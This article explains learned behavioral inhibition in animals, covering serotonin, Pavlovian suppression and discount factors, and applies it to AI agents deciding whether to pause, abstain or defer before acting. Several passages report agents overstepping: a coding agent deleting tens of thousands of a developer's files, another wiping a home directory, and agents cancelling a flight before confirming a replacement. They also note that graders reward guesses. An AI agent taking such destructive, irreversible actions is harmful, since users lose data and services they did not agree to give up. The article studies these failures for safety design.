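# Learned behavioral inhibition as a safety property of reinforcement learning agents

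## What it means for a learning agent to hold back

Behavioral inhibition means withholding or breaking off an action that an animal or a machine would otherwise take, because of a prediction about the action's consequences. For example, a rat may stop pressing a lever for food when it hears a tone that usually precedes a shock. Similarly, a computer program may hold off on deleting a folder because the folder may contain the only copy of something. The inhibition is learned if its trigger comes from experience or training rather than from a rule imposed from outside.

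Psychologists have studied learned inhibition in animals since at least the 1940s, and several theories propose that serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain, plays a part in it. Inhibition now also matters to engineers, who build agents on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and let them run commands, book travel and edit records. Some of these actions are irreversible. Whether an agent that has learned to hold back when it is unsure is safer than one that has not depends a good deal on what triggers the inhibition.

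### The reinforcement learning loop

Both groups describe behavior in the terms of reinforcement learning, the theory of how an agent can learn from rewards and punishments which actions to take. Boureau and Dayan (2010), in *Opponency Revisited*, a review of the neurotransmitters serotonin and dopamine, explain it with an animal in a maze. Each room is a state, its exits are the actions available there, and food and shocks are positive and negative rewards. A policy is the animal's rule for choosing an exit in every room, or more often a set of probabilities over the exits. The value of a room under a policy is the total future reward the animal can expect if it starts there and follows that policy. An animal that knew the true values could always take the exit to the best room.

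A learning agent usually gives later rewards less weight. The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away keeps about a third of its value, and at γ = 0.99 it keeps about nine-tenths. An agent with a high discount factor is therefore more willing to pass up a small immediate reward for a larger one later.

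The animal starts out ignorant of the values and learns them from surprises. Lan and Browning (2022), in *What Can Reinforcement Learning Models of Dopamine and Serotonin Tell Us*, write the surprise, or prediction error, as

δ = R + γ·V(next state) − V(current state)

where R is the reward that arrives with the move. The agent then shifts its old estimate by a fraction α of the error, the learning rate, so that V(current state) becomes V(current state) + α·δ. Suppose a rat values a corridor at 0.5, finds nothing in it, and comes out into a room it values at 1. With γ = 0.9 the error is 0 + 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and with α = 0.1 the corridor's value rises to 0.54.

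This method is model-free: the animal stores values but keeps no map of the maze. A model-based learner keeps a map and simulates paths through it, which takes far more computation but lets it react at once when an outcome changes. The model-free learner has to walk the route again before its values reflect the change.

For a learning agent, standing still is an action with its own value, like any other, and the agent chooses it when that value is the highest available. But holding back can prevent further learning. Boureau and Dayan point out that successful learning repeatedly brings an animal back to rewards but keeps it away from punishments. An animal that avoids a room after one bad shock therefore gathers no further evidence about the room, and if the shocks stop, it may never find out.

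### Pavlovian and instrumental control

Instrumental control means choosing actions by their learned consequences. Animals also have Pavlovian control, in which they learn only to make predictions, and their reactions to those predictions are built in. Predicted food sets off approach, and predicted harm can set off freezing or withdrawal whether or not these help. Experiments called omission schedules penalize animals for automatically approaching a reward, and the animals have trouble learning to keep still.

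The two kinds of control conflict in conditioned suppression. Blackman's *Conditioned Suppression and the Effects of Classical Conditioning on Operant Behavior* describes the original experiment, which William Estes and B. F. Skinner published in 1941. Rats pressed a lever that delivered food at four-minute intervals. Once the rats were pressing steadily, the experimenters began to play a three-minute tone that ended with a shock through the floor. After repeated pairings, the rats pressed at about a third of their usual rate during the tone, even though nothing they did could prevent the shock.

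The trigger for holding back is learned with some precision. In 1968 Robert Rescorla gave groups of rats different chances of shock during a tone and outside it, then played the tone while they pressed a lever for food. If the two chances had been equal, the tone did not change how much the rats pressed, even if shocks had often coincided with it. If shocks had come only with the tone, the rats pressed less during it, and the drop was larger the likelier the shock had been. Their response depended on how much the tone told them about the chance of shock.

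How far an animal suppresses its behavior also depends on how much food it would lose. Stein, Sidman and Brady found in 1958 that rats suppressed their lever pressing only as far as they could without missing more than a tenth of the available food. When the warning signal filled much of the session, they kept pressing during part of the signal. Blackman describes conditioned suppression as the result of classical and operant conditioning working against each other. That description fits these rats better than the idea of a reflex that overrides choice.

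Boureau and Dayan argue that animals have this reflex because trial and error is a disastrous way to learn about predators. Many dangers come from doing the wrong thing in a dangerous place, so stopping is a sensible default for an animal that knows little else. But when the threat is close, doing nothing can be more dangerous than running or fighting.

### Serotonin and Soubrié's hypothesis

Serotonin neurons sit in clusters along the midline of the brainstem. One cluster, the dorsal raphe nucleus, supplies much of the forebrain's serotonin and sends fibers to the cortex, the amygdala and the striatum, among other regions involved in learning values and choosing actions. Serotonin's effects are hard to predict from this anatomy. Boureau and Dayan count at least 14 types of serotonin receptor, two of which push dopamine release in opposite directions.

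Serotonin helps an organism to "arrange or tolerate delay before acting", according to *Reconciling the role of central serotonin neurons in human and animal behavior* (Soubrié, 1986). By the 1980s animal research had linked serotonin to the suppression of behavior, and a common explanation was that lowering serotonin reduced restraint by reducing anxiety. Soubrié reviewed animal experiments on punishment, novelty and the withdrawal of expected rewards, compared the effects of altering serotonin with those of anti-anxiety drugs, and concluded that anxiety was neither necessary nor sufficient for serotonin's control over behavior. Drugs that block serotonin did not markedly relieve anxiety, and patients with signs of low serotonin transmission were often aggressive or suicidal, and more anxious. Blocking serotonin did make animals more likely to respond, especially when an urge to act competed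 with an urge to refrain, or when an obstacle delayed an expected reward.

Soubrié's hypothesis is usually shortened to the claim that serotonin biases animals toward passive over active responding, as in *Activation of serotonin neurons promotes active persistence in a probabilistic foraging task* (Lottem, Banerjee and colleagues, 2018). The experiment in that paper went against this claim, because mice worked longer at a water port before giving up when their serotonin neurons were activated. Soubrié's original wording is compatible with two ideas that later theorists developed separately. One is that serotonin inhibits actions when the animal predicts harm. The other is that serotonin sets the discount factor, which determines how willing the animal is to wait.

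### Pausing, abstaining and deferring

An agent asked to free disk space might find a folder that looks like a duplicate. It can then hold back by pausing, abstaining or deferring. To pause is to delay an action, or halt a task partway, with the option to resume. The agent might pause to compare the files before it deletes anything. To abstain is to decline to act or answer and accept the outcome of doing nothing, so the folder stays and the disk stays full. To defer is to hand the decision to a mentor, meaning a person or a trusted policy, which in this case is the folder's owner. Pausing takes time, abstaining forgoes the reward, and deferring takes up somebody's attention.

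Researchers do not distinguish between these terms. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) count refusing, asking for clarification and withholding a critical action all as abstention in *AgentAbstain*, a test of agents built on language models. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, use "informed abstention" for a pause that blocks the agent's next step without ending the task and leads to a question for the user, one limited check, or a handoff.

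An agent that leaves a folder in place because it lacks permission to delete files is not showing restraint, though it can look that way. To account for this, Liu and colleagues wrote two versions of each task, one in which the agent should act and one with a single change that makes acting wrong. One of their measures counts correct abstention only if the agent also got the first version right, so an agent that cannot do the task gets no credit for abstaining. Inability can still be a reason to abstain, as in two of their eight scenarios, where a tool is missing or broken and the agent has to recognize and report this instead of improvising.

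Refusing a harmful request is a separate case. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of abstention in language models, lists conflict with human values as a reason to abstain, separate from unanswerable questions and low confidence. A model that declines to explain how to build a weapon may be able to answer correctly. The problem in that case is the user's goal, whereas the user who wants disk space has a good goal and the problem is one step toward it.

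A file system that rejects the deletion also stops the agent, without the agent having predicted anything. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian want their pause to depend on an operation's stated requirements, such as the user's explicit approval, rather than on the model's general confidence. They also want the surrounding software to enforce it. If approval were missing, an agent under such a rule would behave the same way as an agent that had learned to wait. The two would behave differently in a case for which nobody had written a requirement.

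Timing also matters, because an agent can only hold back before it acts. Liu and colleagues saw agents cancel a traveler's flight, discover that no suitable replacement existed, and only then report that the rebooking had failed.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

The folder agent is unsure, and theorists distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible randomness, as in the toss of a fair coin. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, such as not knowing a coin's bias, and more evidence could reduce it. The distinction matters for an agent deciding whether to hold back, because pausing to gather evidence helps only with epistemic uncertainty.

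Real cases are harder to sort. Suppose the agent compares folders only by name and size, and 3 percent of those that match on both turn out to differ. Given only names and sizes, that 3 percent is chance, and seeing more cases won't remove it. But the agent could open the folders and check their contents. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on uncertainty in classifiers, makes the general point that measuring additional features can reduce uncertainty that had seemed irreducible. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) goes further and argues that the boundary between reducible and irreducible uncertainty depends on the definitions and the class of models a researcher picks.

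Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proved that a standard definition of epistemic uncertainty, as the kind that more data can reduce, fails in a very simple case. Somebody flips a fair coin and hides the result. The learner must predict a label that matches the result, but all its data come from another place, where the labels have nothing to do with the coin. A million more observations from there would leave its prediction at fifty-fifty, though a single observation from the place where it must predict would settle the answer. This uncertainty is plainly a lack of knowledge, so Young separates epistemic uncertainty that more of the same data can reduce from the kind that only data from elsewhere can reduce. An agent that has cleared thousands of temporary folders may face the second kind when it first encounters a folder of somebody's family photographs.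 Its experience with temporary folders doesn't help it there, and it would do better to look inside or ask.

### The folder in numbers

Deleting the folder gains 1 if it is a duplicate and loses 20 if it is not. Doing nothing gives 0. Asking the owner costs 0.1. The agent puts the chance of a duplicate at 0.97, but it has only a few past cases to go on, and anything from 0.85 to 0.99 would be plausible. The expected value of deleting is

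0.97 × 1 + 0.03 × (−20) = 0.97 − 0.60 = 0.37

and since 0.37 is more than 0, a plain reward maximizer that can only delete or do nothing deletes. Over a hundred such folders it would expect to come out 37 ahead, having destroyed three that were not duplicates. The break-even chance is 20/21, or about 0.952. The agent's estimate lies a little above that line and the plausible range reaches well below it, but the calculation uses only the single figure. An agent with ten thousand past cases behind its 0.97 would do exactly the same.

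Accidents roughly like this have happened. In September 2026, TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reported a developer's account of losing 48,218 files to Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the agent was rebuilding a test environment, mistook links for ordinary folders, and followed them into the live files. A month earlier, Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* described a cleanup tool for temporary files whose safety test wiped out a developer's data folder and a week of work. The accident with the links is a problem for any inhibition that relies on the agent's doubt, because an agent that mistakes a link for a folder may not feel any.

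Ordinary training tends to push the folder agent toward acting rather than holding back, a tendency Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian call compliance bias. Human raters prefer confident, finished work, and the usual benchmarks score completion. In one database benchmark, the grader compares only the final table with the correct one, so an agent that correctly guesses a record number scores as well as one that checked. Some graders of web agents give an abstention the same score, zero, as exposing somebody's credit card. To counter this bias, a designer could raise the penalty for a wrong deletion above about 32, the point at which deleting is no longer worthwhile at an estimate of 0.97. Or the designer could have the agent act on a lower estimate, train in something like the rat's reaction to the tone, or let it ask.

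Whether the agent should hold back is a separate question, and the answer depends on the true chance and the right penalty for the loss. If 0.97 is right and 20 is a fair penalty, leaving the folder alone gives up 0.37 on average, and an agent that did this with every folder would be useless for clearing disks. If the true chance is nearer 0.85, deleting loses on average. The agent has too few past cases to tell which situation it is in.

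## Inhibition triggered by predicted punishment

In Estes and Skinner's experiment, a rat that hears a tone predicts a shock and presses its lever less. In several theories, serotonin contributes to both the prediction and the slowing. These theories developed from opponency, the idea that the brain handles good and bad events with two opposing systems.

### Serotonin as dopamine's opponent

One reason to expect two systems is that a neuron's firing rate cannot go below zero. Consistent with the prediction error δ, dopamine neurons fire in a burst when a reward is better than predicted and pause when a predicted reward fails to arrive. But they fire so slowly at rest that a pause can barely distinguish an outcome slightly worse than predicted from one that is much worse. A second group of neurons that fired more when outcomes were worse than predicted would avoid this limit.

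In 1991, William Deakin and Frederico Graeff proposed that serotonin fibers from the dorsal raphe nucleus to the amygdala and frontal cortex strengthen learned fear and hold an animal back from harm it can foresee. They proposed that other serotonin fibers run to the periaqueductal gray, a midbrain region that organizes fight and flight, and restrain those reactions. According to *Panic Disorder*, a review of that region's role in panic, this arrangement may be adaptive because it keeps an animal from fighting or fleeing while a threat is only potential or remote. Graeff and colleagues (1996), in *Role of 5-HT in stress, anxiety, and depression*, tested the theory by injecting a drug into the dorsal raphe to block serotonin release. The animals became worse at inhibitory avoidance, which means avoiding harm by staying put. Lan and Browning's summary of the theory describes the fibers to the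 periaqueductal gray as promoting fight and flight, whereas Graeff and colleagues wrote that these fibers inhibit both.

Deakin and Graeff also proposed that the balance of dopamine and serotonin in the ventral striatum determines whether an animal approaches or holds back. Most of the support comes from drug experiments. Animals depleted of serotonin behave much like animals on amphetamine, and drugs that boost serotonin reduce feeding and effort for rewards, both of which dopamine promotes. However, there is more evidence that serotonin suppresses dopamine than that dopamine suppresses serotonin, and in some experiments raising serotonin in part of the striatum also raised dopamine.

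Daw, Kakade and Dayan (2002), in *Opponent interactions between serotonin and dopamine*, turned this opposition into equations. They began with an animal whose life does not divide into separate trials, and measured each reward against r̄, the average reward per moment over the long run:

δ = r − r̄ + V(next state) − V(current state)

This error needs no discount factor because subtracting the average reward, r̄, keeps the sum of future rewards from growing without limit. Daw and colleagues proposed that dopamine carries the fast-changing part of the error and that the slow background level of serotonin carries r̄.

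Their example is a hungry person who receives grains of chocolate cereal at random moments. At first r̄ is zero and each grain counts in full. As r̄ rises, the same grain produces a smaller net signal and less pleasure. When the cereal stops, r̄ falls slowly, and until it has fallen the net signal is negative, so the person is upset. Psychologists had described this sequence of delight, habituation and disappointment in the 1970s. In this part of the theory, a high background level of serotonin means that things have been going well.

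Daw and colleagues then added punishment by making the two chemicals mirror images of each other.

| Signal | Timescale | What it carries |
|---|---|---|
| Dopamine bursts | Moments | Outcome better than predicted |
| Dopamine background level | Long run | Average punishment |
| Serotonin bursts | Moments | Outcome worse than predicted |
| Serotonin background level | Long run | Average reward |

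In the model, the dopamine and serotonin signals each include a small part of the error carried mainly by the other, to account for the pauses in dopamine firing. In one version the split is 80 to 20, so an unexpected shock of size 1 raises the serotonin signal by 0.8 and lowers the dopamine signal by 0.2. Subtracting the serotonin change from the dopamine change still gives the full error of −1.

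Daw and colleagues called the serotonin bursts speculative and cited only a few hints of them in recordings. More than a decade later, Cohen and colleagues (2015) still saw "little evidence" in earlier work that serotonin neurons signal punishments in awake animals. By then Dayan had given up the symmetrical scheme. Boureau and Dayan called it "not tenable", partly because it did not account for Pavlovian reactions and partly because new experiments had separated whether an outcome is good or bad from whether the animal must act or keep still, which the scheme had conflated. Lan and Browning describe the background signal as average punishment, which slows behavior, whereas the 2002 paper described it as average reward.

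### A chain of thoughts that can stop

The simpler idea that serotonin stops an action when the animal predicts a bad outcome outlasted the four signals. *Serotonin, Inhibition, and Negative Mood* (Dayan and Huys, 2008) uses this idea to address a puzzle about depression. If serotonin helps to predict bad events, lowering it should make people feel better. Yet lowering serotonin in people who have recovered from depression can bring the symptoms back, and the standard drugs for depression raise it.

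Dayan and Huys simulated trains of thought. A thought is an action that leads from one state of mind to another, and a train ends when it arrives at an outcome. The simulation has 1,000 states in four blocks:

- 400 hopeful thoughts, which carry no reward themselves
- 400 gloomy thoughts, which carry none either
- 100 good outcomes, with rewards above zero
- 100 bad outcomes, with rewards below zero

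The rewards come from the two halves of a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, so a good outcome averages about 0.8 and a bad one about −0.8.

Each thought has eight links. A gloomy thought has three to other gloomy thoughts, three to bad outcomes, one to a hopeful thought and one to a good outcome. A hopeful thought has the reverse. Under the fixed policy, the learner follows links at random and cannot learn to prefer any of them. Dayan and Huys fixed the policy to separate the effect of stopping from the effect of choosing well.

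These figures are enough to work out how bad a gloomy thought is. Call its average value x. By symmetry a hopeful thought is worth −x, and with a discount factor of 0.9

x = 0.9 × (3x − x − 3 × 0.8 + 0.8) / 8

which gives x ≈ −0.23.

Serotonin enters as a chance of breaking off. At each thought the train continues with a probability that depends on the thought's estimated value V:

P(continue) = 1 if V is zero or more
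P(continue) = exp(α·V) if V is negative

The number α sets the strength of the inhibition. At α = 0, no train of thought is inhibited. At α = 20, the strength that Dayan and Huys used for a normal brain, a value of −0.01 leaves an 82% chance of continuing and a value of −0.1 leaves 13.5%. For −0.23, the true value of the average gloomy thought, the chance is about 1%. When a train breaks off, it restarts from a randomly chosen thought.

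The learner does not know the values and starts with all of them at zero. Each time a train moves on, it corrects its estimate by the usual rule, with a learning rate of 0.05:

V(current) becomes V(current) + 0.05 × [0.9 × V(next) − V(current)]

If the train of thought breaks off, the estimate doesn't change. Dayan and Huys also considered a rule that moves the estimate toward zero when this happens, but they mostly report the version without it. This makes their result stronger, because any error in the estimates then comes from missing experience rather than from a rule that treats each stop as a harmless ending.

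Suppose a gloomy thought leads to an average bad outcome three times in a row. Its estimate falls from 0 to −0.036, then −0.070, then −0.103, and the chance of continuing past it falls from 100% to 49%, 25% and 13%. The estimate is now less than halfway to −0.23. From here the learner learns from only about one visit in eight, and less often as the estimate gets closer to the truth.

### Safe, and wrong about the danger

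Dayan and Huys simulated 20,000 trains of thought. With no inhibition, the learner's value estimates matched the true values apart from some random scatter, and trains ended in good and bad outcomes equally often. With the inhibition strength α set to 20, trains reached worse outcomes less often, which raised the average reward during learning. But the learner seldom followed gloomy thoughts to the end, so it overestimated their value. These errors grew with stronger inhibition, while the estimates for hopeful thoughts stayed fairly accurate.

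The errors do no harm while the inhibition lasts. A learner that values a gloomy thought at −0.15 when its true value is −0.23 still stops there about 95% of the time. Dayan and Huys then cut the inhibition without allowing any new learning, to model a sudden loss of serotonin. The average outcome fell sharply. With no inhibition at all, it fell by more than 100%, to slightly below zero, because this set of outcomes happened to contain a little more bad than good. The share of time spent among hopeful thoughts fell from 55% to 50%, which is their true proportion.

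The learner also had large negative surprises when its trains of thought continued to bad outcomes, while surprises at good outcomes hardly changed. Dayan and Huys weighted each surprise by its probability, so the increase in negative surprise partly reflects how much more often the trains of thought now reached bad outcomes. They argue that such surprises are especially damaging because there is good evidence that people mind bad experiences less when they expect them, at least in the case of physical pain.

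Dayan and Huys's answer to the puzzle is that low serotonin hurts because it removes the inhibition of trains of thought that end badly, in a person whose expectations formed while that inhibition was in place. A tendency to dwell on bad memories makes this worse. When they removed the inhibition in their model and restarted broken-off trains mostly from low-valued thoughts, the share of time spent in hopeful thoughts dropped to 27%. They acknowledge that this is an incomplete explanation of depression. Only about half of formerly depressed people relapse when their serotonin is lowered, and in some patients blocking other brain chemicals has more effect.

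In a less noticed result, Dayan and Huys let the simulated learner favor links to thoughts with higher values. When this preference was strong enough, the learner did better without inhibition. Every gloomy thought in the simulation has a link to a hopeful one, so a learner that chooses well can escape by following it, unless inhibition breaks off the train of thought first. Inhibition therefore helps only a learner that chooses badly, which fits Boureau and Dayan's view of stopping as a default for an animal that knows little else.

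### Why the mistake lasts

When a reflex prevents harm, the learner can't find out how bad the harm would have been. This argument depends on several features of the simulation, and changing any of them could weaken it.

The learner learns only from its own completed steps. A rat that watched another rat get shocked, or a person who read a warning, could correct the estimate without taking the risk. The model also leaves out anything the learner might do after it stops. In the psychologist Jeffrey Gray's theory of behavioral inhibition, which Dayan and Huys drew on, conflict between approaching and avoiding makes an animal stop, then explore and assess the risk. An agent that stopped to look at the contents of a folder would be closer to Gray's animal than to the simulated learner, and it might soon get the information it lacked.

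The reflex preserves the learner's starting estimates, so the direction of the error depends on them. Dayan and Huys started every estimate at zero, which is too high for a gloomy thought, and without enough experience to correct them, the estimates stayed too high. If the learner had started by valuing every thought at −0.5, it would have continued past any of them only about once in 22,000 visits. Its estimates would then have been far too low, even for hopeful thoughts, and it would have been equally unable to correct them.

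Stopping also has no penalty in the simulation, because the learner starts another train of thought and misses only the outcome it avoided. An animal that stops in a maze, by contrast, may go hungry. Dayan and Huys ran a further simulation in which rewards lay behind punishments, and they called the resulting interaction between stopping and seeking reward "counterintuitive". They left open how much inhibition would be best, which depends on how much the learner would lose by finding out the truth about a dangerous state and how useful that knowledge would be.

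Finally, the reflex depends on the same value estimate that it keeps the learner from updating. Dayan and Huys gave each thought a single net value, in which good prospects can cancel out bad ones. As an alternative, they suggested that any prediction of harm might stop an action even if the expected rewards outweighed it. Artificial agents with a separate fear module are based on a similar idea. Predicting harm separately would not solve the updating problem if the agent still learned about harm only by suffering it.

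For the learner to fail after the inhibition is gone, the inhibition must also have been blocking actions that the learner would have chosen based on its own estimates. An engineer could create this situation by training an agent behind a safety filter, software that blocks dangerous actions, and later removing the filter. The agent would have behaved well throughout training without learning much about the blocked actions.

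### Lowering serotonin in people

The brain makes serotonin from tryptophan, an amino acid that it gets from food. Researchers can lower serotonin in healthy people for a few hours with a drink that contains plenty of other amino acids but no tryptophan. This reduces the supply of tryptophan to the brain, and in animals it can cut brain serotonin by up to 90%. For comparison, the same people on another day, or a separate group, get a balanced drink that includes tryptophan. In *The role of serotonin in reward, punishment and behavioural inhibition in humans*, Faulkner and Deakin counted 36 such experiments on inhibition, punishment and related questions.

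One such experiment gave Dayan and Huys some early support. People had to press one button for a picture paired with a symbolic reward and another for a picture paired with a symbolic punishment. The outcome followed the picture whether or not they pressed correctly, so they could not avoid the punishment by holding back. They still failed more often on the punishment button, and this difference disappeared after the depleting drink.

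Crockett, Clark and Robbins (2009), in *Reconciling the role of serotonin in behavioral inhibition and aversion*, designed a task to separate stopping a movement, slowing down under threat of punishment, and caring about the punishment at all. People saw a checkerboard of 25 squares in two colors and had to press a button if a target color was in the majority and hold still if it was not. Easy boards had a 16 to 9 split and hard ones 13 to 12. In some blocks people won points for correct answers, 10 for one type of answer (pressing or holding still) and 1 for the other. In other blocks they lost 10 points or 1 for mistakes. The answer with the larger stake varied between blocks, so both rewards and punishments could favor pressing or holding still.

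After placebo, people responded more slowly in the punishment blocks than in the reward blocks. After tryptophan depletion, this slowing disappeared. People could still withhold a response as well as before when the task required it, and they still shifted toward whichever answer carried the smaller penalty. The slowing shrank more in people whose blood tryptophan had fallen further. Crockett and colleagues concluded that serotonin is critical for inhibition triggered by predicted punishment, but not for inhibition in general or for registering that an outcome is bad.

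This is close to what Dayan and Huys proposed, and the experiment provides evidence about cause because the researchers changed tryptophan levels themselves. The correlation with the size of the tryptophan drop is weaker evidence, since people whose levels fall further may differ in other ways. The drink also acts on the whole brain, and researchers dispute whether all its effects come from serotonin. The slowing looks like a Pavlovian reaction, although people who expect to be punished for mistakes may also have reason to take their time.

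Robinson, Cools and Sahakian (2012), in *Tryptophan depletion disinhibits punishment but not reward prediction*, found a related effect in 41 healthy women, 21 of whom had a tryptophan-depleting drink. The women predicted rewards and punishments in a task whose rules sometimes reversed.

Gaber, Dingerkus and colleagues, including Crockett, repeated the checkerboard task in *Studying the effects of dietary body weight-adjusted acute tryptophan depletion* (2015) and did not find the slowing again. In this double-blind study, 12 women and 12 men each had both drinks, at least a week apart. The depleting drink clearly worked on the blood, where the ratio of free tryptophan to the amino acids that compete with it for entry to the brain had fallen by 84% after three hours.

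But people were no slower under punishment than under reward after either drink. Even the balanced drink produced no slowing for depletion to abolish. The study is therefore good evidence that the slowing is fragile, but weaker evidence about whether serotonin causes it when it does occur. Unlike Crockett and colleagues, Gaber and colleagues did not pay people according to their points, so a loss of 10 points may have meant little. Still, people had noticed the penalties. In both conditions, they avoided the answer with the larger penalty and slowed down after an actual punishment, though not before one.

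People also responded faster after the depleting drink, in 503 milliseconds on average against 559 after the balanced one, and were slightly less likely to press when they should have held still (16.2% against 19%). A general loss of restraint should have made these mistakes more common, so it probably doesn't explain the faster responses. Practice may explain part of the difference in speed. Fifteen of the 24 people had the depleting drink on their second visit, when responses tended to be faster anyway, and the drink's effect on speed depended on the order in which people had the two drinks.

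In this study, the balanced drink raised the tryptophan ratio by 67% from its level that morning, so it was not a neutral control. The experiment compared people with lowered tryptophan to people with raised tryptophan, and either drink could have caused a difference between them.

Animal experiments can show where in the brain serotonin matters, which a serotonin-lowering drink cannot. According to *Role of Central Serotonin in Anticipation of Rewarding and Punishing Outcomes*, a study of marmosets, depleting serotonin throughout the brain makes animals more sensitive to punishment when they choose what to do next, but less inclined to suppress a response because of it. Dayan and Huys's model allows for this apparent contradiction, because a learner without serotonin's inhibition continues toward punishments and is affected more strongly by them. The marmoset study depleted serotonin separately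 in the amygdala and the orbitofrontal cortex to see whether one region could account for both effects.

### Raising serotonin for a week

If low serotonin weakens inhibition, high serotonin should strengthen it. Common antidepressants are a poor test of this because they only slow the removal of serotonin that neurons have already released. Early in treatment, the neurons respond by firing less, which can limit how much they release. Fenfluramine makes neurons release serotonin whether or not they are firing. It became available for this kind of research after regulators licensed it for a severe form of epilepsy in 2020.

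Colwell, Tagomori and colleagues (2024), in *Direct serotonin release in humans shapes aversive learning and inhibition*, gave 26 healthy young people 15 milligrams of fenfluramine twice a day for about eight days, and 27 others a placebo. The study was randomized and double-blind. Everyone did a set of tasks before the first dose and again at the end.

In one task, people had to press a key for most pictures but hold back for one in five. They had 400 milliseconds to respond, and happy faces, fearful faces or scrambled images appeared as distractions. The fenfluramine group correctly held back about 10 percentage points more often than the placebo group. They were no less accurate when they had to press, but they took about 17 milliseconds longer. The delay was 21 milliseconds with fearful faces and 15 with scrambled images. A statistical model of their decisions suggested that only fearful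 faces made them start each trial leaning toward not pressing.

The delay with scrambled images shows that raising serotonin increased restraint even without a threat, whereas Crockett and colleagues had found that lowering it left general restraint unchanged. Colwell and colleagues conclude that serotonin limits impulsive action in both emotional and neutral settings, and more strongly in unpleasant ones. This is closer to Soubrié's original hypothesis than to the idea that serotonin restrains action only when punishment is predicted. However, the fearful faces were distractions and responding had no bad consequences, so we cannot tell from this task whether more serotonin would strengthen the slowing that Crockett and colleagues saw before a possible loss.

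In another task, people chose repeatedly between two symbols, one of which was the better choice 70% of the time. With some pairs they could win money, and with others they could lose it. The fenfluramine group learned to win as well as the placebo group, but when they could lose money, they picked the better symbol about 9 percentage points less often and took a quarter of a second longer to decide. In a reinforcement learning model fitted to the choices, this difference came from a weaker response to losses, not from slower learning. If serotonin simply signaled punishment, raising it with fenfluramine should have strengthened the response to losses.

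People in this task only loosely resemble the simulated learner, which was protected from bad outcomes and therefore badly informed about them. They had to choose one of two symbols on every trial and saw the outcome, so inhibition could not have kept them from experiencing losses. The weaker response also did not reduce their overall earnings, since the two groups earned similar amounts.

Colwell and colleagues assigned the drug at random, so they can say that it caused these differences. Serotonin's role is inferred from earlier work, mostly in animals, in which low doses released serotonin without changing dopamine. They did not measure serotonin in their participants' brains, and fenfluramine also binds weakly to some other receptors. Because the drug reaches every serotonin synapse for a week, the study also can't show which pathway matters or whether the effect depends on brief bursts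 of serotonin or on its background level.

Dayan and Huys suggested a more direct test of their model in 2008. People would learn a task with several steps while their serotonin was low, then repeat it with normal serotonin. They should avoid bad outcomes more than people who had learned with their inhibition intact, because they would have learned from experience how bad those outcomes are. People who learned with raised serotonin should explore more. The experiments with checkerboards, faces and pairs of symbols required only a single decision at a time, so participants could not abandon a course of action before finding out where it led.

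## Waiting, patience and the discount factor

Animals also hold back when they expect something better later. A rat that keeps its nose in a food hole until a pellet drops gives up other activities, even though nothing threatens it. In *Metalearning and Neuromodulation* (2002), Kenji Doya proposed that serotonin controls this restraint by setting the discount factor γ. More serotonin would raise γ and make the animal more patient.

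### Serotonin as the discount factor

Doya (1999), in *Metalearning, Neuromodulation and Emotion*, had outlined the idea at a conference three years earlier. A learning program depends on a few settings, such as the learning rate, which a human expert usually tunes by trial and error. Settings that suit one task may fail in another. Even primitive animals adjust to new surroundings without an expert, so Doya inferred that the brain tunes its own settings. The likeliest means were four chemicals that small groups of cells release across much of the brain, and Doya matched each to one quantity:

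- Dopamine carries the prediction error δ.
- Serotonin sets the discount factor γ.
- Noradrenaline sets how consistently the animal picks the action that currently looks best.
- Acetylcholine sets the learning rate α.

An adjustable γ is useful because no single value suits every task. *Chapter 9. Meta-Learning*, from a course at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST), where Doya works, gives a rule of thumb for setting γ to 1 − 1/n when the goal is about n steps away, which is 0.9 for ten steps and 0.99 for a hundred. A γ that is too low makes the animal impulsive, and one very close to 1 makes it slow to learn. At γ = 0.99, for example, a steady reward of 1 per step adds up to a value of 100. The prediction error then mostly reflects differences between large value estimates and responds little to the reward just received.

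Deleting the possibly duplicate folder at once is worth 0.37 to the agent. Suppose a free check will show, one step later, whether the folder is a duplicate. An agent that waits for the result gains 1 with probability 0.97 and otherwise leaves the folder alone, so waiting is worth 0.97γ. This is more than 0.37 whenever γ is above about 0.38, so even a rather impatient agent would wait.

Checking first has less of an advantage if the harm comes late. Suppose nobody misses the files until ten steps after the deletion, so the penalty of 20 is delayed until then. At γ = 0.9, the discounted expected penalty falls from 0.6 to 0.6 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.21, and the agent values deleting at once at 0.76. It still prefers the check, which is worth 0.87, but by a much smaller margin. The minimum γ at which it waits rises from 0.38 to about 0.86.

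### Rats and mice that wait

Doya's group first tested whether serotonin rises while an animal waits. Miyazaki, Miyazaki and Doya (2011), in *Activation of the central serotonergic system in response to delayed but not omitted rewards*, used a probe to sample serotonin in the dorsal raphe nucleus of six rats as they moved between a food site and a water site. In one half-hour period, rewards came immediately. In another, the rats had to hold their noses in a hole for up to 4 seconds before each reward, and in a third, they received food on only about one visit in three. Serotonin rose above its resting level by 16% with immediate rewards, 31% with delayed rewards and 14% with intermittent rewards.

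The intermittent condition tested the theory that serotonin is dopamine's opponent. If serotonin signaled missing rewards, it should have been highest when two visits out of three produced no food. Instead, it was about the same as with immediate rewards, while dopamine was lower. However, the probe took a sample only every five minutes, too slow to tie the serotonin to any particular moment.

*The Role of Serotonin in the Regulation of Patience and Impulsivity* (Miyazaki, Miyazaki and Doya, 2012) describes recordings from single neurons, probably serotonin neurons, that fired steadily while a rat waited. They fired faster when the rat was waiting for food or water than when it was waiting for a tone that signaled them. When the wait grew too long, the firing stopped before the rat gave up. This order fits the idea that the firing keeps the rat waiting, but it can't prove it.

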